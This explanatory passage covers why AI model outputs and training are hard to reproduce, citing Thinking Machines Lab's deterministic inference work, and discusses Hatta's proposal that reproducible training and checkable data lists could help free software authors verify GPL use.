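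Repeatability is hard to achieve because computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server groups users' requests differently from a quiet one, which changes the order and sometimes the model's answer. Thinking Machines Lab fixed this for one small model and got identical answers 1,000 times in a row, but the model produced text about 61.5% more slowly. Another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. Repeatability is even harder in training, because results can also vary between types of chip.

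For free software authors, the main benefit would be a list of training data that outsiders could check. If a company trained on a GPL library but left it off the list, anyone who repeated the training from the listed data would almost certainly get different weights. Authors now have no comparable way to check what a company says about its training data. Repeating the training of a large model would cost far too much for a volunteer project, so Hatta suggests starting with small models and having shared institutions check samples of the training process.

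Reproducibility is not legally binding on its own. Hatta proposes that governments require it for systems used in areas such as public procurement and safety-critical medicine. This requirement would apply whether or not training infringes copyright, but a company that sells only to private customers could still keep everything secret. Even a fully reproducible model could write a closed copy of a GPL program, and documenting the training would not oblige the model's maker to give anything back to the program's authors.
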